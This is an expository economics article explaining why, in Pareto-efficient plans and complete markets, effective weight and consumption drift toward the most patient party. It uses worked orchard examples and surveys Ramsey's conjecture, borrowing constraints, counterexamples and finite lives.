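# Why the most patient party comes to control a shared plan, and when it does not

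## Discounting, efficient plans and the weights behind them

In economics and decision theory, a person or group is more patient the more they value later benefits relative to earlier ones. Partners in a firm, heirs to an estate and states that pay into a joint fund often have to share a single plan even though they differ in patience. If they agree on a plan that no change could improve for all of them, it gives the impatient ones more at first and the patient ones more later. Under standard assumptions, the most patient party ends up with nearly everything.

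Suppose Petra and Ivan own equal shares of an orchard that yields 100 crates of fruit every year, forever, and the fruit can't be stored. They like fruit equally and differ only in patience. Petra, who is more patient, multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.95 for each year of delay, while Ivan multiplies it by 0.90. The obvious arrangement is for each of them to take 50 crates every year.

Both can do better than that. A crate ten years away is worth about 0.60 of a crate today to Petra and about 0.35 to Ivan. Suppose she gives him one crate now for two crates in ten years. Valued in today's crates, Petra gives up 1 and gains about 1.20, while Ivan gains 1 and gives up about 0.70. These figures hold for small trades, which barely change what an extra crate is worth to either of them. Further trades like this move Ivan's fruit towards the present and Petra's towards the future, until there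 is no swap that both would accept. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, call this the multiple-cakes problem, with one cake to divide per period. They treat it as obvious that the most impatient members should get a larger share early on and a falling share afterwards.

### Discount factors and discount rates

The number by which a party multiplies value for each period of delay is its discount factor, written β. It lies below 1, and a higher β means more patience. A party that consumes c₀ now, c₁ next year and so on has total discounted utility

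U = u(c₀) + β u(c₁) + β² u(c₂) + …

where u turns one year's consumption into that year's satisfaction. If the future is uncertain, the party takes the expected value of this sum, using its own probabilities. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give every trader in their model a utility of this form, and most of the literature does the same.

The discount rate, −ln β, expresses this preference as a rate of decline per period. A factor of 0.95 per year is a rate of about 5.1%, and 0.90 is about 10.5%. Some papers, including *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018), use 1/β − 1 instead, which turns 0.95 into 5.3%. The difference matters only when someone compares a rate of one kind with a rate of the other.

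The discounting here applies to satisfaction, not money. β excludes other reasons people prefer money early, such as earning interest or expecting to be richer later. For simplicity, the factor is also the same for every year of delay. Gollier and Zeckhauser cite evidence that people's discount rates fall as the delay gets longer.

Real people seem to differ greatly in patience. Gollier and Zeckhauser report a study by Warner and Pleeter of American servicemen's financial decisions, which found a mean discount rate of 17.5% a year and individual rates from 0% to 70%. Estimates across the wider literature range from −6% to 55,700%. Some of that spread must come from the methods used, and Gollier and Zeckhauser accept that differences in time horizon may explain part of it, but they see no reason to suppose that everyone's underlying patience is the same.

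### Efficient plans as weighted sums

A plan is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no feasible change would benefit one party without harming another. Giving each owner fifty crates every year for ever is not efficient, because the swap above benefits both. Efficiency is a weak requirement, and an efficient plan need not be fair. A plan that gives Petra the whole crop every year is efficient, since any change in Ivan's favour would leave her with less fruit. Efficient plans range from those that favour Petra to those that favour Ivan.

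All of them share a mathematical form, and the later results rest on it. Plot every pair of lifetime utilities that some feasible plan would give the two owners, with Petra's on the horizontal axis and Ivan's on the vertical. The efficient plans lie along the upper right-hand edge. Now suppose that the plotted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Then through each point on the edge one can draw a straight line that has the entire region on one side. Along that line some weighted sum

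λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂

is constant, and no feasible plan lies beyond it. The plan at that point therefore gives the highest value of the sum that any feasible plan can reach. The slope of the line fixes the ratio of λ₁ to λ₂, the initial weights.

Convexity can come from diminishing returns. If each extra crate in a year adds less satisfaction than the one before, averaging two plans gives each owner at least the average of the two plans' utilities. Convexity can also come from lotteries. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for several principals. The agent can choose at random between whole policies before it starts, so any average of two policies' expected utilities is achievable.

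Without either of these, the result can fail. For example, suppose two parties must choose one of three indivisible options, which give them utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is efficient, because switching to either of the others makes one party worse off. Yet no pair of weights selects it. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum of utilities is always 4, while the better of the other two has a sum of at least 5. If the parties can toss a coin between the first two options, each has an expected utility of 5, so the third option is no longer efficient.

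*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) states that when the set of possible utilities is closed and convex, every efficient point maximises some weighted sum of utilities with no negative weights. Conversely, any point that maximises such a sum is efficient if all the weights are positive. If Ivan's weight is zero, a planner may be indifferent between two plans that are equally good for Petra, and may pick the one that needlessly leaves Ivan worse off. This cannot happen when every party starts with a positive weight, as in the usual survival models.

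Harsanyi's theorem gives the same weighted-sum form to choices under risk. In Critch and Russell's version, when principals share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a policy is Pareto-optimal for them if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities for some fixed weights. Shared beliefs matter because parties who disagree about the future have reason to bet with each other.

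The parties settle λ once, and it multiplies a party's total discounted utility. That total discounts utility in year t by βᵗ, so the party's influence over what happens that year depends on λβᵗ. Its effective weight is λβᵗ as a share of the sum over all parties. This share changes over time even though λ is fixed.

### What the weights stand for

The weights have meaning only relative to the units of utility. If every number on Ivan's utility scale is doubled and his λ is halved, the plan stays the same. So equal weights do not by themselves mean equal treatment, and anyone who proposes them must also say how the two utility scales compare.

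Within a coalition, the weights λ can be read as reflecting each party's bargaining power in the founding bargain. Che and colleagues prove that any efficient outcome can arise from a series of negotiations of the kind John Nash described. In the generalised version they use, the parties maximise the product of their gains over having no deal, with each gain raised to a power that measures that party's bargaining strength.

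In a market there is no planner and no founding bargain, and the weights reflect initial wealth, though they are not proportional to it. Logarithmic utility, a common assumption, means that a given percentage rise in consumption always adds the same satisfaction. A trader with this utility consumes the fraction 1 − β of wealth each period and invests the rest, as in a worked example by Blume and Easley. Petra would then consume 5% of her wealth in the first year and Ivan 10% of his. Since each owns half the orchard, Ivan consumes about 67 crates that year and Petra about 33. To reproduce this outcome, a planner would have to give Ivan twice Petra's initial weight because he is less patient, even though they are equally wealthy.

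Economists also infer the weights from data. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes Indian villages where both income and consumption rise from landless households to big landowners. The lecturer explains that if the villagers share risk efficiently, the differences in average consumption between groups reflect each group's weight, λ.

### From plans to markets

Most results about how patient and impatient parties fare in the long run concern markets, but their proofs are about efficient plans. Two ideas connect markets to these plans.

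The first is complete markets, in which the parties can buy and sell claims today on consumption at every future date and in every possible event. In the orchard, that means contracts such as "one crate in year 12 if there is a late frost". The parties don't have to sign all of these on the first day. Blume and Easley point out that a simpler set of assets, called Arrow securities, is enough if people can trade them afresh every period. Each Arrow security pays one unit if a particular state of the world occurs next period and nothing otherwise.

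The second is the first welfare theorem, by which every competitive equilibrium in complete markets is Pareto-optimal. The proof is short. Suppose that some other feasible plan would make Ivan better off and leave Petra no worse off. Ivan's part of that plan must cost more than his wealth, or he would have bought it already. Petra's part must cost at least as much as her wealth, or she could have bought it and had money left over for something better. Together the two parts cost more than everything the owners have. But the plan uses only the fruit that the orchard yields, and that fruit is worth exactly what they have. So no such plan exists. (The total value of all future fruit must be finite for the comparison to make sense, and Blume and Easley build this into their definition of prices.)

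Whatever is true of all efficient plans is therefore true of every equilibrium in complete markets. If the impatient party's consumption dwindles in every efficient plan with positive weights, it also dwindles in every such equilibrium, though no one intends it. The argument does not apply when markets are incomplete.

### Vanishing, surviving and being satisfied

With the numbers above, Ivan's 67 crates fall to about 40 by year 20, 12 by year 50 and fewer than one by year 100, but never reach zero. Blume and Easley say that a party vanishes if its consumption tends to zero over time, and survives otherwise. Ivan therefore vanishes, even if the decline takes centuries, because the definition concerns only the limit, not how fast consumption falls. Under uncertainty, a party can also survive but be negligible. It regains a sizeable share of consumption again and again, but so rarely that the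 fraction of time it holds such a share tends to zero.

Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total resources stay between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. In a growing economy, a party's consumption can rise for ever while its share of the total goes to zero, so the share determines whether the party has vanished.

A party's weight in the plan, its share of consumption and its satisfaction by its own standards are distinct, though easy to confuse. With logarithmic utility the first two are equal. More generally, the link between them depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Alcalá shows that if all parties have the same γ and the standard power form of utility, consumption shares are proportional to the weights raised to the power 1/γ. Suppose Petra has 90% of the effective weight and Ivan 10%. Petra gets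 90% of the fruit at γ = 1 (the logarithmic case), 75% at γ = 2 and nearly 99% at γ = 0.5. If each party has a subsistence minimum, a party whose weight falls to zero still receives that minimum. In some plans there is no fruit to divide because the parties must take one decision in common, and a party's weight is only its say over that decision.

A party's satisfaction is even less closely tied to its weight. Ivan values the plan, in which his share shrinks towards zero, as highly as a steady 53.5 crates a year for ever, and Petra values her side of it as highly as a steady 52.5. Both figures beat the 50 they would each get from an equal split. Ivan's weight dwindles because he traded his later crates for earlier ones on terms he liked. A party with almost no weight may also lose nothing by it, if the dominant party happens to want the same things. However, Ivan and Petra's valuations are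 from the day of signing. In year 50, with 12 crates to Petra's 88, Ivan may well wish he had kept to the equal split.

Economists have given different answers about who survives economically, mostly because they have modelled different economies. The oldest answer is that only the most patient survive, whatever each party earns and whatever capital it starts with. Hayashi (2020) traces this answer from a conjecture by Frank Ramsey in 1928 to later proofs by Becker, Bewley, and Mitra and Sorger.

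A second answer is that survival depends on accurate forecasts as well as patience. Parties who disagree about the future in effect bet on it, and those with worse forecasts lose. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find that only discount factors and beliefs determine who vanishes in any Pareto-optimal allocation, and they combine the two in a single survival index. In a later overview, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), they stress that attitudes to risk do not affect survival as long as markets are complete and total resources are bounded.

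The third position starts from those provisos. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list conditions under which markets can fail to select for correct beliefs, including incomplete markets and consumption that grows too quickly. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that the curvature of preferences can matter even when total consumption is bounded. In a market with very many small traders, one trader's consumption can grow without limit relative to its starting level, and traders with γ below 1 have a stronger incentive to save, so they are more likely to survive.

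## How weight shifts to the most patient party in an efficient plan

All of these answers build on one calculation, which shows how an efficient plan divides a good between parties who differ only in patience. Suppose the same orchard has two different owners, Anna and Bruno. Anna multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.99 for each year of delay, and Bruno by 0.95. Their founding bargain favours Bruno, with initial weights of 0.9 for him and 0.1 for Anna. The crop is still 100 crates a year, and the fruit still doesn't keep.

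### The condition for an efficient split

Write aₜ for the crates Anna gets in year t and bₜ for the crates Bruno gets. Let the subscript 1 stand for Anna and 2 for Bruno. An efficient plan maximises λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂, the weighted sum of their total discounted utilities. If we sort the terms of that sum by date, year t contributes

λ₁β₁ᵗ u₁(aₜ) + λ₂β₂ᵗ u₂(bₜ)

Because nobody can store fruit, the split in one year doesn't limit the split in any other. The planner can therefore choose aₜ and bₜ separately for each year to maximize this expression, subject to aₜ + bₜ = 100.

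Suppose the planner moves a sliver of fruit from Bruno to Anna. Per crate moved, the sum gains λ₁β₁ᵗu₁′(aₜ) and loses λ₂β₂ᵗu₂′(bₜ), where u′ is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more fruit. If the gain exceeds the loss, the planner should move more fruit to Anna, and if it falls short, the planner should move some back. At the best split the two are equal:

λ₁β₁ᵗ u₁′(aₜ) = λ₂β₂ᵗ u₂′(bₜ)

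This is the first-order condition. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, derive a version of it for any number of traders who also face uncertainty. Rearranging it gives

u₂′(bₜ) / u₁′(aₜ) = (λ₁/λ₂) × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ

The right-hand side is the ratio of Anna's effective weight to Bruno's. It starts at 0.1/0.9, or one to nine, and is multiplied each year by β₁/β₂ = 0.99/0.95, an increase of about 4.2%. The ratio therefore grows without limit, and so must the left-hand side.

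That can happen only if Bruno's marginal utility rises without limit or Anna's falls to zero. Anna never has more than 100 crates, so her marginal utility never drops below u₁′(100), which is positive. Bruno's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, and since returns diminish, his consumption must shrink towards zero. Blume and Easley use this argument to show that some traders' consumption shrinks towards zero, and it requires them to assume a ceiling on the economy's total resources.

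Whether Bruno's share ever reaches zero depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, the marginal value of fruit is unlimited when a person has almost none, so it is always worth giving Bruno a little. Le Van and Vailakis (2001), in *Existence of a competitive equilibrium in one sector growth model*, make a similar assumption, and in their model every party with a positive initial weight consumes something at every date. If each owner's satisfaction is instead ln(1 + crates), the first sliver of fruit has a limited value, and Bruno gets nothing from year 166 onwards. Le Van and Vailakis note that Bewley found such a cut-off date, and that his proof implicitly puts an upper bound on marginal utility.

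The derivation does not require the crop to be the same every year. In a poor year the planner divides fewer crates by the same rule. The derivation also allows the owners to save. Alcalá shows that a group that pools its capital and chooses how much to invest each year can decide separately how to divide that year's consumption, using the same weights.

### How fast the weight moves

As a share of the total, Anna's effective weight in year t is

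λ₁β₁ᵗ / (λ₁β₁ᵗ + λ₂β₂ᵗ)

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, so the left-hand side of the rearranged condition is aₜ/bₜ. Each owner's share of the crop therefore equals their effective weight. The table also gives Anna's crates when both owners have a relative risk aversion, γ, of 2.

| Year | Anna's effective weight (%), and her crates if γ = 1 | Anna's crates if γ = 2 |
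|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| 25 | 23.8 | 35.8 |
| 53 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| 165 | 99.0 | 90.9 |
| 276 | over 99.9 | 99.0 |

The ratio of Anna's weight to Bruno's doubles about every 17 years, but her share follows an S-shaped curve. With logarithmic utility, she gains less than half a crate a year at first, about one crate a year when their shares are roughly equal, and very little once Bruno has almost no crates left.

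The crossover date, when the two weights are equal, comes from setting their ratio to 1 and solving for t:

t* = ln(λ₂/λ₁) / ln(β₁/β₂)

The numerator measures how far the founding bargain favours Bruno. The denominator is the gap between the two discount rates, about 5.13% a year for Bruno and 1.01% for Anna, or 4.12 percentage points. So t* = 2.197/0.0412, or about 53 years. If Anna had started with the larger weight, there would be no crossover, because she would lead throughout.

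The crossing year depends on the gap between the rates, not their level. Two much less patient owners, with factors of 0.80 and about 0.768, would also cross in year 53, because the ratio of their factors is the same.

The crossover date depends on the logarithm of the initial relative weight, so even a very lopsided bargain delays it only a little. If Bruno's initial weight were ten times larger relative to Anna's, at 90 to 1, the crossover would come only about 56 years later, in year 109. To delay it by 500 years, he would have to multiply his relative weight by about 900 million. The gap in patience has a much stronger effect. If Bruno's factor were 0.98 instead of 0.95, the crossover would come in about year 216 with the original weights.

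A higher γ makes consumption change more gradually but doesn't change the crossover date. At γ = 2 the ratio of the owners' consumption is the square root of the ratio of their weights, so equal weights still give equal shares, and unequal weights give less unequal shares than before. Anna starts with 25 crates instead of 10, and she takes about 276 years rather than 165 to reach 99 crates to Bruno's one. People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption over time, so it takes a larger shift in weight to move a given amount of fruit.

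### Why both owners gain

In complete markets, trade would lead to this plan if Anna owned about 36% of the trees and Bruno about 64%. With logarithmic utility, Anna would consume 1% of her wealth in the first year and Bruno would consume 5% of his. She would therefore eat one ninth as much fruit as he does that year, which matches their weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

Without any trade, Anna would eat 36 crates every year and Bruno 64. Anna would value a crate in year 100 at about 0.37 of a crate today and Bruno at about 0.006, a ratio of about 62. Both would therefore gain from a small swap in which Anna gives Bruno crates now and, for each one, receives between about 3 and 168 crates in year 100.

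Diminishing returns make each swap less attractive than the last. In the finished plan, Anna has 10 crates in year 0 and 87 in year 100, while Bruno has 90 and 13. Both then value a crate in year 100 at about 0.042 of a crate in year 0, so no swap between those two years can help them both. When the first-order condition holds, the same is true of every pair of years.

Anna eats less than her own trees produce for the first 39 years and more after that. Yet at the start she values the plan as highly as a steady 48.6 crates a year for ever, compared with the 36 she would have without trade. Bruno values his side of it as highly as a steady 75.8 crates a year, compared with 64 without trade. The two figures add up to about 124 crates a year, while under any fixed division they could add up to no more than the 100 the orchard yields.

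Bruno gives up influence mainly over years that matter little to him. If he received the same benefit every year forever, about 94% of its total value, by his discounting, would come before the crossover. By Anna's discounting, only about 42% would, so most of what she cares about comes later. The years after year 165, when Bruno has less than one crate a year, account for about 0.02% of his total.

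### Weights that move from year to year

A planner can also compute the same plan one year at a time by updating the weights. Lucas and Stokey (1984) developed this framework in *Optimal growth with many consumers*. Anderson (2004) uses it in *The dynamics of risk-sensitive allocations* and explains that the current weights summarize everything about the past that matters for dividing consumption now and later.

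In each period the planner does two things. It divides the current crop, and it promises each party a level of utility from the next period onwards. It then picks next period's weights so that a planner who starts afresh with those weights will deliver exactly what the first one promised. In Alcalá's version, these conditions lead to a simple rule:

new weight = old weight × own discount factor ÷ average discount factor

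The average counts each party's discount factor in proportion to its current weight. In the orchard, it starts at 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.954. Anna's weight in year 1 is therefore 0.1 × 0.99/0.954, or about 0.104, and Bruno's falls to about 0.896. Repeating this step t times gives the formula for effective weight above.

A party's weight rises while its discount factor is above the group's average and falls once it is below. As weight moves towards patient parties, the average rises, so the group discounts the future less and less. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) also found this in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*.

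With three or more parties, someone of middling patience can gain weight for a long time before losing it. Suppose Bruno starts with a weight of 0.9, Anna with 0.001, and a third owner, Clara, whose discount factor is 0.97, with 0.099. Clara's weight overtakes Bruno's in about year 106, and she has the largest share of the crop until Anna passes her in about year 225. From then on Clara's share dwindles as Bruno's did.

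Equally patient parties never gain on each other, because the rule multiplies their weights by the same number every year. If Clara's discount factor were also 0.99, and she and Anna started with weights of 0.04 and 0.06, their weights would always stay in the ratio of two to three. With logarithmic utility, Clara would end up with close to 40 crates and Anna with close to 60. Le Van and Vailakis prove similarly that, in an economy with production, the consumption of every party with the highest discount factor settles at a positive level. The terms of the founding bargain therefore permanently affect how the most patient parties divide the crop among themselves, although they only delay the decline in everyone else's share.

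Greater numbers don't stop impatient owners from losing weight either. Fifty owners with Bruno's discount factor affect Anna's weight the same way a single owner with their combined initial weight would. Their weights stay in the same proportion to one another while their combined weight shrinks.

Alcalá notes that under the updating rule, a party whose weight is zero at any date has no weight at any later date. A party given no weight in the founding bargain therefore gets nothing, however patient it is. The long-run winner is the most patient party among those that start with some weight, even if that weight is tiny.

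The framework also covers preferences that aren't a simple discounted sum. Dana and Le Van (1987), in *On the structure of pareto-optima in an infinite horizon economy*, studied parties with recursive preferences, who value a plan based on what they consume now and how they value the rest of the plan. Alcalá credits their later papers with extending Lucas and Stokey's approach to unbounded returns and more general discounting.

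If everyone has the same discount factor, the weights stay constant. Anderson describes a common discount factor, together with shared information, as the usual assumption in macroeconomics. Each party's consumption then depends only on the total available and the fixed weights, so the parties always divide equal crops the same way.

### How the units of utility change the dates

The dates in the example depend on a choice of units. If a party gets one unit of satisfaction every year for ever, its discounted total is 1/(1 − β), which is 100 for Anna and 20 for Bruno. When a planner gives Anna's total a weight of 0.1 and Bruno's a weight of 0.9, Anna's larger total partly makes up for her smaller weight.

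A planner might prefer to multiply each party's total by 1 − β before applying the weights. This turns the total into an average of the party's yearly satisfaction, with earlier years counting for more, so that a steady benefit of one unit a year counts as one for everybody. Anna's utility is then multiplied by 0.01 and Bruno's by 0.05. If the planner keeps the weights at 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio of Anna's influence to Bruno's in year 0 is 1 to 45 instead of 1 to 9. Anna's influence overtakes Bruno's in year 92, about 39 years later than it would without this adjustment.

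The scaling doesn't change the limit, because it multiplies the ratio of effective weights by a fixed number and the ratio still grows by 4.2% a year. But it can determine whether the impatient party leads for fifty years or ninety.

The planner can also rescale the utilities and adjust the weights to keep the original plan. The weights then become about 0.36 for Anna and 0.64 for Bruno, which are the shares of the orchard they would need to own to reach this plan by trading. With logarithmic utility, the weights on rescaled utilities always match shares of initial wealth. By that measure, Anna starts out much stronger than her one crate in ten suggests, because she is fairly wealthy but chooses to consume little of her wealth early on.

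### What the result assumes

The ratio of weights grows at a steady pace because both discount factors are constant. If a party became less patient as it grew richer, the growth could slow or stop. Anderson reports that Lucas and Stokey found conditions of this kind under which the weights settle and every party keeps some weight.

The owners also agree on how likely future events are. In Blume and Easley's more general version, the ratio of marginal utilities also depends on how probable each trader thought the events that actually occurred. A trader who thought them more probable gains weight relative to one who thought them less probable, which can offset or add to the advantage of being more patient.

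Without a ceiling on the total, Anna's consumption might grow so large that the rising ratio of weights no longer forces Bruno's consumption towards zero. Blume and Easley say that their conclusions still hold if the ceiling rises slowly enough, but may fail if it rises too quickly. Growth matters especially when the parties differ in γ. The derivation also requires a finely divisible good. If the parties have to choose between a few indivisible options, a steady shift in weight may leave their decision unchanged for years and then reverse it all at once.

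Finally, the parties have to keep to the plan. Suppose the planner started over every January with the original weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Anna would get 10 crates every year, so she would keep making the early sacrifice and never receive the later crates meant to repay it. This fixed division is inefficient because both owners could gain by trading early fruit for late. A planner who carries the updated weights forward avoids this, and Alcalá shows that a group whose weights follow the rule has no reason to revise its plan as time passes.

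The group's preferences have that consistency, but Bruno, like Ivan, may still regret the deal later. Efficiency in this derivation depends only on how each party values the plan at date 0. *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (2026), which deals with attitudes to risk rather than differences in patience, calls this kind of optimality "myopic".

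## Ramsey's conjecture that the patient end up owning the capital

The orchard yields the same crop no matter what its owners do. But in most economies people can save, and their savings pay for machines and buildings that raise later output. Patience then affects who owns the capital as well as who consumes when. Ramsey's conjecture is that patience alone determines who ends up with the capital.

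### What Ramsey argued

The idea comes from the last two pages of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928). Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, imagined families that live for ever and discount future satisfaction at constant rates that differ from family to family. He assumed that some finite income, x₁, gives a family all the satisfaction it can have, a state he called bliss, and that no family can live on less than x₂.

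He then supposed that the economy had settled down, with a constant interest rate r. A family with a discount rate below r would keep raising its spending until it reached bliss, while one with a discount rate above r would keep cutting its spending until it reached subsistence. Once everyone's spending had settled, society would therefore be divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

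Adding up the families' incomes gives the interest rate. Let n be the number of families, m(r) the number with discount rates below r, c the total capital and f(c) the national income. Then

f(c) = m(r)x₁ + (n − m(r))x₂, with r = f′(c)

At a higher r, more families are thrifty, so the total income on the right is larger. Capital is also scarcer, so the national income on the left is smaller. In general, therefore, only one interest rate balances the two sides.

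In this argument, every family with a discount rate below r, which could be half the population, reaches bliss. Later economists dropped the idea of bliss and assumed that more consumption always adds some satisfaction. Under that assumption, only the most patient can stay wealthy.

Ramsey's argument also covers only constant paths. In a footnote, he assumed that every family is already at rest, because otherwise some families' savings would keep matching other families' borrowing only by "an extraordinary accident". He did not show that an economy starting somewhere else would ever reach this state, and he warned that reaching equilibrium might take centuries even when everyone has the same discount rate. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, note that economists nevertheless came to treat his conclusion as a "folk result" about where every such economy ends up in the long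 run.

### How saving drives down the return

Suppose Anna and Bruno, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, now earn wages and can invest in capital. Let R be the gross return, the amount that one unit saved this year pays back next year. At 5% interest, R is 1.05.

Saving a little more costs a household u′(cₜ) in satisfaction this year. It brings R times as much consumption next year, which the household values today at βRu′(cₜ₊₁) for each unit saved. A household that is free to save or borrow adjusts until the two are equal:

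u′(cₜ) = βR u′(cₜ₊₁)

If βR is above 1, marginal utility must be lower next year than this year, so consumption rises over time. With steady wages, the household has to build up wealth to pay for that rise. If βR is below 1, consumption falls over time and the household runs down its wealth. If βR equals 1, both stay constant.

Each household therefore has a break-even interest rate, 1/β − 1, which is about 1.01% for Anna and 5.26% for Bruno. Suppose capital is scarce at first and earns 8%. Both households save, and the capital stock grows. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls. Once it drops below 5.26%, Bruno starts spending down his savings. Anna keeps saving until the return is close to 1.01%, then holds what she has.

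At that return, βR is about 0.96 for Bruno. With logarithmic utility, he wants his consumption to shrink by about 4% a year, the same rate at which his effective weight falls relative to Anna's in an efficient plan.

The economy can't settle at a return much above 1.01%, because Anna would keep accumulating wealth. It can't settle below 1.01% either, because neither household would want to hold capital. This is the strongest argument that patience alone decides ownership. Higher wages, more starting capital or greater numbers don't help households like Bruno's, because none of these changes the return at which saving stops. The argument assumes that households forecast correctly and that wealth doesn't change how patient they are.

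Le Van and Vailakis prove that, in an economy with complete markets, the capital stock converges from any positive starting value to the level at which the highest discount factor times the gross return equals 1. In the long run, the economy invests as if everyone were as patient as its most patient members.

The argument also takes for granted that a single number describes a household's patience. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, study households with present bias, which multiply the value of everything after today by an extra factor b. In their simplest case, with logarithmic utility and capital earning a fixed share of output, a household consumes this fraction of its lifetime wealth each period:

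(1 − β) / (1 − β + bβ)

The household that consumes the smallest fraction of its wealth each period ends up with everything. A household with β = 0.99 and b = 0.5 consumes about 2%, so it loses out to one with β = 0.985 and no present bias, which consumes 1.5%. A single household still takes over, but it need not be the one with the highest β. Drugeon and Wigniolle find that when the return on capital does not fall as capital accumulates, a change in productivity can alter which household dominates.

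### What the impatient live on

Whether Bruno ends up with nothing depends on whether he can borrow against his future wages. Robert Becker's 1980 model allows no borrowing. Mitra and Sorger explain that it has only one constant equilibrium, in which the most patient household owns all the wealth and every other household consumes exactly its wages. In this equilibrium Bruno owns no capital but still lives on his wages.

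In 1982 Truman Bewley studied the same question with complete markets, which let Bruno sell claims on his future wages. Bruno keeps working, but more and more of his pay goes to his creditors, and his consumption dwindles to zero, as it did in the orchard.

In *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015) connect the two cases by letting each household borrow up to the present value of its wages over the next N periods. In the only steady state, every household except the most patient has borrowed as much as it can. The most patient household owns all the capital and is owed all the debts.

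Their budget constraint gives Bruno's consumption in this state. If his wage is w and the interest rate is r, the most he can owe is w(1 − 0.99ᴺ)/r, where 0.99 is Anna's discount factor. Yearly interest on that debt is w(1 − 0.99ᴺ), which leaves him w × 0.99ᴺ of his wage to consume. The table assumes that Anna and Bruno each earn 100 a year in wages and that the capital yields 100 a year.

| Years of wages Bruno can pledge | Bruno's yearly consumption | Anna's yearly consumption |
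|---|---|---|
| 0 (Becker's case) | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 90 | 210 |
| 30 | 74 | 226 |
| 100 | 37 | 263 |
| No limit (Bewley's case) | 0 | 300 |

The total is always 300, because only technology and Anna's patience determine the long-run capital stock. Easier credit therefore makes long-run consumption more unequal without changing its total. Bruno may still welcome easier credit, as he welcomed the trades in the orchard.

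The ban on borrowing protects Bruno's later income by blocking trades that both households would welcome. In Becker's steady state, Anna would gain by lending at any rate above 1.01%, and Bruno would gain by borrowing at any rate below 5.26%. The steady state is therefore not Pareto-optimal, so results about efficient plans can't show that an economy without borrowing reaches it.

### Whether an economy reaches that state

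Mitra and Sorger prove the conjecture for Becker's economy in continuous time, which Ramsey had also used. Their households live for ever, foresee future wages and returns perfectly, and can't borrow. One household is strictly more patient than all the others. In every equilibrium, that household owns the entire capital stock after some finite date. The theorem does not establish how far off that date is.

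They also prove that wages, the return on capital and each household's consumption converge to their steady values wherever the economy starts. Although nobody can borrow, no other path of investment would allow more total consumption at some times without allowing less at others. This property is weaker than Pareto optimality because it doesn't depend on how consumption is divided among households.

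The result fails in some economies where time passes in separate periods, such as years. According to Mitra and Sorger, Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that, however long the economy has run, each less patient household will have no capital at some later date, though it may build up savings again between such dates. Mitra and Sorger also describe an example by Michael Stern in which the less patient households' capital does not tend to zero.

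Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey equilibrium*, went further with an example in which even the most patient household runs out of capital infinitely often. They call this a strong refutation of the claim that the most patient household must eventually own everything.

Even when the return is low, an impatient household has a reason to save if it can't borrow and expects its wages to fall. With logarithmic utility and a return of 1.01%, Bruno would save part of this year's wage if he expected next year's to be more than about 4% lower. If the economy's capital stock swings up and down, wages swing with it, so this reason to save can recur.

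These examples depend on the technology. Becker, Borissov and Dubey report that the most patient household does end up with all the capital if total income from capital always rises with the capital stock. The common textbook assumption that capital earns a fixed share of output meets this condition. The condition fails when extra capital lowers the return so much that capital owners as a group earn less. Becker, Dubey and Mitra give a more general sufficient condition.

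Becker, Borissov and Dubey also construct an economy that alternates for ever between two levels of capital while the most patient household owns all of it. In their model capital wears out completely within one period, so a period has to be fairly long. Where people can adjust their savings often and capital lasts for years, the continuous-time result is probably the better guide. The counterexamples still show that a difference in patience alone does not make the conjecture true in every economy.

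### Finite lives and newcomers

A more serious objection is that people die. Ramsey worked out a case in which people care nothing for their heirs, start adult life without capital and spend all their savings before they die. Those with discount rates below the interest rate save when young and spend the money later, while those with higher rates borrow when young and repay the debt later. If births are spread evenly over time, each group's total capital or debt stays constant, so the most patient never end up owning all the capital.

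Gârleanu and Panageas (2010), in *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold*, find something similar in a model of financial markets. They note that when people live forever, differences in preferences generally lead one type to dominate wealth and consumption. In their model, no type comes to dominate, because everyone faces a constant risk of death and newborns have the same endowments whatever their preferences. The two types differ in their attitudes to risk and in how readily they shift consumption over time, not in their discount rates. But the reasoning should also apply to patience, because death cuts short the growth of any one person's wealth.

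With logarithmic utility and the same return for both, the ratio of Anna's consumption to Bruno's grows about eightfold over 50 years. If their successors start out as equals, that advantage disappears and has to build up again.

How far this weakens the conjecture depends on inheritance. Gârleanu and Panageas assume that people leave no bequests, and that insurance companies pay them an income while they live and take their wealth when they die. If Anna instead leaves her capital to an equally patient daughter, who later does the same, the family behaves much like one of Ramsey's immortal families. If her heirs are no more patient than average, they may spend much of the fortune.

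Newcomers can change who ends up owning the capital, even if nobody dies. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model population growth as the arrival of new people who live for ever and start with no wealth. Existing households ignore the newcomers' welfare when they plan. If firms can substitute capital for labour and utility has the standard power form, the economy has a single steady state in per-person terms. In that state, depending on the case, either only the most patient own capital or some less patient people own some too.

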